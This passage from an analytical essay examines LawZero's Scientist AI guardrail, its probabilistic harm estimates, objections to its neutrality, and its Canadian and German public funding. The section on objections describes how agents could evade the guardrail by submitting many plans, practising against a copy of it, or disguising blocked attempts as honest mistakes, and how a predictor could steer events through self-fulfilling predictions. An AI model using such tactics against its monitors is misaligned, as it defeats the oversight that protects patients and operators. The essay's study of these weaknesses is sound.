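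An ordinary language model learns from "this drug is safe" and "this drug is dangerous" in much the same way, as text to imitate. LawZero wants to separate factual claims from opinions in the training data, so that its system can learn that somebody called the drug safe without treating the statement as true. One part of the system then proposes explanations, and a neutral second part estimates how probable they are. LawZero also wants to avoid rewarding an answer during training for what happens in the world afterwards.

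The first planned use of Scientist AI is as a guardrail for other companies' agents. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional article from November 2026, it would estimate the probability that an agent's next action will cause harm and block the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

Suppose that an agent working for a hospital wants to delete a folder of old files to free up space. The guardrail considers two explanations of what the folder contains. It gives a 90% probability that the files are duplicates, in which case deleting them has a 0.1% chance of harming a patient. It gives a 10% probability that they are the only copies of some medical records, in which case the chance of harm is 60%. The overall probability of harm is

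0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.0609, or about 6%.

If the hospital has set the threshold at 1%, the guardrail blocks the deletion, even though it thinks the files are probably duplicates. An employee then finds the same records in a backup. The guardrail lowers the probability of the second explanation to 0.5%, and the calculation becomes

0.995 × 0.001 + 0.005 × 0.6 ≈ 0.004, or 0.4%.

The agent may now delete the folder. These numbers are invented, but they show why LawZero wants a system that reports its uncertainty accurately. A guardrail that just picked the most likely explanation would have allowed the deletion the first time.

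If an agent took 1,000 independent actions, each with a 0.4% chance of harm, the probability that it would cause harm at least once would be about 98%. Keeping the total risk near 1% would require a threshold of about 0.001% per action. The guardrail would have to judge very rare events accurately, with few past examples to learn from. One of the Alignment Project's Canadian projects studies how to measure such failures.

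### Can a predictor stay neutral?

A serious objection to the whole design is that predictions can change what they predict. If a trusted system warns that a bank is about to fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make it fail. A system rewarded for accuracy could therefore learn to make predictions that cause their own outcomes. It would then be steering events without having been given a goal, which LawZero is trying to avoid.

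LawZero's answer is the restriction on training, which it calls consequence invariance. If training never adjusts the system in response to the effects of its answers, the system has no chance to learn which answers bring about convenient results. This seems a good reply for training, but it is harder to maintain once customers are using the product. A company that finds its guardrail too cautious may replace it with a version that blocks less, and the effects of the system's answers then influence its design through people's choices between versions.

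Agents could also search for gaps. Suppose a guardrail misses one harmful plan in a thousand. An agent that can submit a thousand different plans has about a 63% chance of getting at least one past it. The operator could reduce that chance to about 0.5% by shutting down any agent after five blocked attempts. But this would help less if the agent could practise against a copy of the guardrail elsewhere, or if its failed attempts looked like honest mistakes.

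Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reported in July that LawZero had produced a formal safety case for a non-agentic AI that monitors, evaluates and blocks other models. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, so the two governments made their promise before anyone could buy Scientist AI or test a finished version.

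Even a perfectly accurate guardrail would need somebody to define harm and set the threshold. Everyone would count an injured patient as harm, but people would disagree more about an agent that screens job applicants and rejects too many from one ethnic group, especially if each rejection looks reasonable alone. AI ethics researchers have studied such cases for years, and a guardrail that judges one action at a time could easily miss them. Facts alone cannot determine how much risk a hospital or an employer should accept for other people, although Wildberger, the German minister for digital transformation, says that Scientist AI works purely from facts.

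### From the first donors to two governments

LawZero started with about US$30 million from donors including Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and the institute had funded earlier work on existential risk, so this money came from the network that the funding explanation describes. The total was more than 12 times Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to Mila. Bengio expected it to pay for about 18 months of basic research, which would have taken LawZero to the end of 2026.

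LawZero's next funder was the Gates Foundation. *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that the grant was for new benchmarks and algorithms, and that LawZero did not disclose the amount but said its total funding had risen from US$30 million to more than US$35 million. This suggests a grant of roughly US$5 million if no other large gift arrived that summer. The foundation wants to use AI to reduce poverty and improve health, and wants poorer countries to help design the technology. Those aims are closer to the concerns of AI ethics than to preventing human extinction.

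Government interest became public in February 2026. On 14 February, Solomon and Wildberger signed a declaration in Munich on AI cooperation that listed LawZero's kind of research as a possible subject for joint work. Five days later in New Delhi, Solomon said that Ottawa had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" of LawZero. Hemmadi (2026), in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*, reports that the organisation was raising money to grow from about 30 staff to more than 200. LawZero could not yet say how much it wanted, though other press reports mentioned more than C$100 million.

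LawZero announced the sum, a commitment of "up to" C$300 million, on 16 September at the ALL IN conference in Montréal. BetaKit wrote that LawZero had "secured" C$300 million, which sounds more definite. According to *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*, a report by the Polish broadcaster TVN24, Canada is contributing C$150 million and Germany €100 million.

| Date | Funder | Amount | Stage |
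|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and others | About US$30 million | Raised by the launch |
| August 2025 | Gates Foundation | Undisclosed, but it took the total above US$35 million | Grant announced |
| February 2026 | Canada | No sum given | Letter of intent |
| September 2026 | Canada | C$150 million | Commitment |
| September 2026 | Germany | €100 million, or just over C$160 million | Commitment |

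The last two amounts total more than C$310 million, which is above the ceiling. The most likely reason is rounding or a different exchange rate, so TVN24's figures are best read as approximate.

LawZero's announcement does not mention a signed funding agreement or give payment dates, conditions or the number of years. Ottawa can take months to settle such details. It promised Cohere C$240 million in December 2024 (Government of Canada, *Deputy Prime Minister announces $240 million for Cohere to scale-up AI compute*, 2024) and finalised the investment on 20 March 2025, still describing it as "up to" C$240 million (Government of Canada, 2025). With a similar delay, LawZero's agreements would be ready around the end of 2026.

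### How much of LawZero's money could be public

The donors' US$35 million is worth about C$48 million at the exchange rate in Bloomberg's *Canada Funds Quantum Firms to Keep Them From Flocking to US* (2025), which gives C$92 million as US$66.8 million. If both governments pay everything they have promised, their share of the total will be C$300 million of C$348 million, or about 86%. The table shows how much that share depends on what happens next.

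| Case | Public money | Donations | Public share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both governments pay the full C$300 million | C$300 million | C$48 million | 86% |
| Canada pays C$150 million and Germany nothing | C$150 million | C$48 million | 76% |
| Both pay in full, but donations have doubled since August 2025 | C$300 million | C$96 million | 76% |
| The governments pay a tenth of the ceiling | C$30 million | C$48 million | 38% |

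The third case matters because donations have probably grown. For example, LawZero now lists the chip company NVIDIA among its backers, without saying how much it gave. But public money would exceed the known donations once the governments had paid about 16% of the ceiling. LawZero will soon be mainly publicly funded unless most of the commitment goes unpaid or donors give far more.

Before adjusting for inflation, Canada's C$150 million alone exceeds the C$125 million that Ottawa budgeted in 2017 for the entire first phase of the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy. Much of the award's size is due to computing power, on which LawZero has said it expects to spend the vast majority of its money. The award would therefore pay for far fewer researchers than a university programme with the same budget.

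### Why the ministers said they were paying

Both governments gave sovereignty and trust as their main reasons. By sovereignty they meant the ability to develop and run important technology without depending on foreign companies or states. Solomon said the investment would help ensure that the next generation of AI was built "on Canadian terms". Mélanie Joly, the industry minister, also cited good jobs and domestic capacity. Wildberger talked about technological sovereignty too, but he also described Scientist AI as an alternative to agents that might prove uncontrollable.

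Sovereignty explains the practical arrangements well. LawZero will set up dedicated computers in Canada with the Canadian companies Hypertec and 5C, and open an office in Berlin. Even if Scientist AI never worked, Canada would keep the computing capacity, and Canada and Germany would both gain researchers. The Munich declaration likewise dealt mostly with computing power, commercialisation and skills, and the ministers presented it as a way to reduce strategic dependence on others.

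It is less clear that a guardrail would make either country independent. A Canadian hospital that used Scientist AI to check the actions of Anthropic's Claude would still depend on Anthropic, an American company, for the agent. The hospital would gain a modest but worthwhile kind of sovereignty, because it would have a second opinion from an organisation with no stake in selling Claude and could stop an action that Anthropic's own safeguards had allowed.

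A Canadian guardrail also would not protect Canadians from a system that a foreign laboratory had lost control of, unless that laboratory chose to use the guardrail. Mark Carney seems to have recognised that Canada could not manage such risks alone. Two days before the award, according to TVN24, he told Bloomberg that the world needed an institution, independent of AI developers, to oversee the industry.

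The argument about trust closely follows the national strategy of June 2026, which emphasizes adoption. In its announcement, LawZero calls for AI systems "trustworthy enough to be adopted". Bengio has another reason to want trustworthy AI, since he thinks an untrustworthy system could kill a great many people. On the day of the award, he again said that he wanted his children and grandchildren to have a future. The minister and Bengio can support the same project for these different reasons, at least until a safety measure would slow adoption.

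Solomon had announced the letter of intent months before the summer's incidents with AI agents, so they cannot explain Ottawa's initial interest, but they may well have made the final sum easier to defend. By mid-September, several researchers from large AI companies had also publicly warned that AI could kill everyone. Both LawZero and Bengio referred to recent events in the announcement.

### LawZero's claim to independence

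BetaKit quotes LawZero as saying that it is a non-profit "to ensure it is insulated from market and government pressures". Non-profit status does give it some protection from the market, since it has no shareholders who could demand a profitable product or hurry a release, and it does not need to sell an agent of its own. But NVIDIA, which has given it money, sells chips to AI developers and profits when they build larger systems. The gift does not prove that NVIDIA has any influence over LawZero, but it means LawZero's finances are not entirely separate from the industry.

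The second half is harder to defend now that two governments may provide most of the money. Non-profit status prevents owners from taking profits, but a large funder can still set conditions or decline to renew its support. Ottawa's agreements with CIFAR include performance conditions, and it would be surprising if LawZero received C$150 million without any.

Government funding could bring ordinary kinds of pressure. A minister who has promised jobs and sovereign technology will want a demonstration before an election, and might prefer a commercial guardrail to slower research on whether the guardrail can be trusted. LawZero could also find it awkward to criticise its main funder. The government wants businesses to adopt AI quickly, whereas Bengio has called for a ban on developing superintelligence. If the government opposed a law that he thought necessary, his staff might have to consider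 the consequences of disagreeing publicly.

LawZero's defenders can point out that relying on two governments is safer than relying on one, because Canada and Germany have different elections and ministers, and that the independent board could refuse an unreasonable condition. Relying on philanthropists also has dangers, and public funding at least gives members of Parliament a reason to ask what LawZero is doing. Be Giant goes further and presents Scientist AI as technology that will be "answerable to public institutions". An organisation can hardly be both fully answerable to public institutions and fully insulated from government pressure. LawZero could reasonably aim for something in between, such as public accounts and outside review with no political control over its findings, but it would need to explain where the boundary lies.

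### Objections from the earlier disputes

BetaKit's report on the award quotes Solomon and Bengio but no critics. Still, several objections that Canadians had already made to AI spending would apply to the award. Bengio founded both Mila and LawZero, and Pisano runs Mila and sits on LawZero's board. In 2020, Colleret and Gingras objected to similar overlaps among Québec's AI organisations, although having a board member from the institute where LawZero started is useful and fairly normal.

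The rights groups that boycotted Ottawa's 2025 consultation might object to how the government set its priorities and to the water LawZero's computers would use. They might also point out that a technical guardrail, however good, gives a person no right to appeal a decision.

Canada's C$150 million commitment to LawZero is 20 times the C$7.5 million received by the Québec AI ethics observatory OBVIA. The gap makes it easier to understand Dhanya Sridhar's fear in 2023 that funding would shift towards research on rogue AI, but it does not show that ethics research lost anything. OBVIA's first money came from Québec, not Ottawa, and without LawZero, a minister who wanted sovereign computing power would probably not have spent the C$150 million on ethics research.

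### Did the donors lead the governments?

The order of payments suggests that philanthropists built something the state then took over. They paid for LawZero's first researchers, which gave ministers an existing organisation to support. Ottawa's letter of intent followed eight months after the launch, and the large commitment came about three months before the first donations were due to run out. LawZero calls its philanthropic funding "catalytic", a fundraising term for money meant to attract more.

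A grant that CIFAR announced in the month LawZero launched strengthens this case. It gave Bengio's team C$100,000 for work on a similar monitor. The donors' US$30 million was worth about 400 times as much. Public funders supported the idea, but only on the scale of a university project. Without private money, Bengio might have had two postdocs working on it instead of an organisation that could credibly request C$300 million.

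Bengio was already prominent before donors funded LawZero. He had built Mila largely with public money, and by 2025 he had a Turing Award and was leading the international report on AI safety. Canadian taxpayers had therefore paid for much of what made him attractive to donors, and the same reputation would have given him access to ministers. On this account, his reputation led to both the donations and the government money, and the donations came first only because foundations can decide faster than governments.

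Ottawa was already funding AI safety research before LawZero existed, which weakens the claim that LawZero's donors persuaded the government to care about it. Philanthropy may still have influenced the government earlier and less directly, because officials who read about AI safety in 2024, like Bengio in 2023, were partly reading work that philanthropists had made possible.

Cohere's funding suggests that neither account is complete. Cohere is not a safety charity, but Ottawa promised it up to C$240 million because the government wanted Canadian computing power and a Canadian developer of language models. LawZero offered some of the same advantages, along with a famous founder and a subject that was in the news. A government already committed to sovereign AI might have funded almost any large project led by Bengio.

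The most useful comparison would be a scientist of similar standing who had no private donors and asked Ottawa for a similar sum to work on AI safety, but Canada has no such case. AI Governance and Safety Canada is a partial comparison. It also began with an American grant but had no famous scientist, and it has struggled to pay even one employee. This fits the view that Bengio's standing mattered more than the donors' support. But the group does advocacy and does not need a data centre, so it would never have asked for a comparable sum.

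Government records could narrow the possibilities. Briefings for the letter of intent might show whether officials treated the private donations as proof that LawZero was sound, or hardly considered them. The funding agreements could show whether either government required LawZero to keep raising private money. If the donations were a condition of the award, they helped LawZero get it.

LawZero's hiring may affect the relationship between AI ethics and AI safety more than who funded it first. It has so far drawn many of its researchers from Mila, where people in both fields already work, so its first donors did not create a community cut off from the rest of Montréal. To grow from about 30 employees to more than 200, it would have to recruit much more widely. It could hire people who study discrimination and accountability to help define the harms that Scientist AI should block, or it could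 rely on engineers and let customers set the definition.
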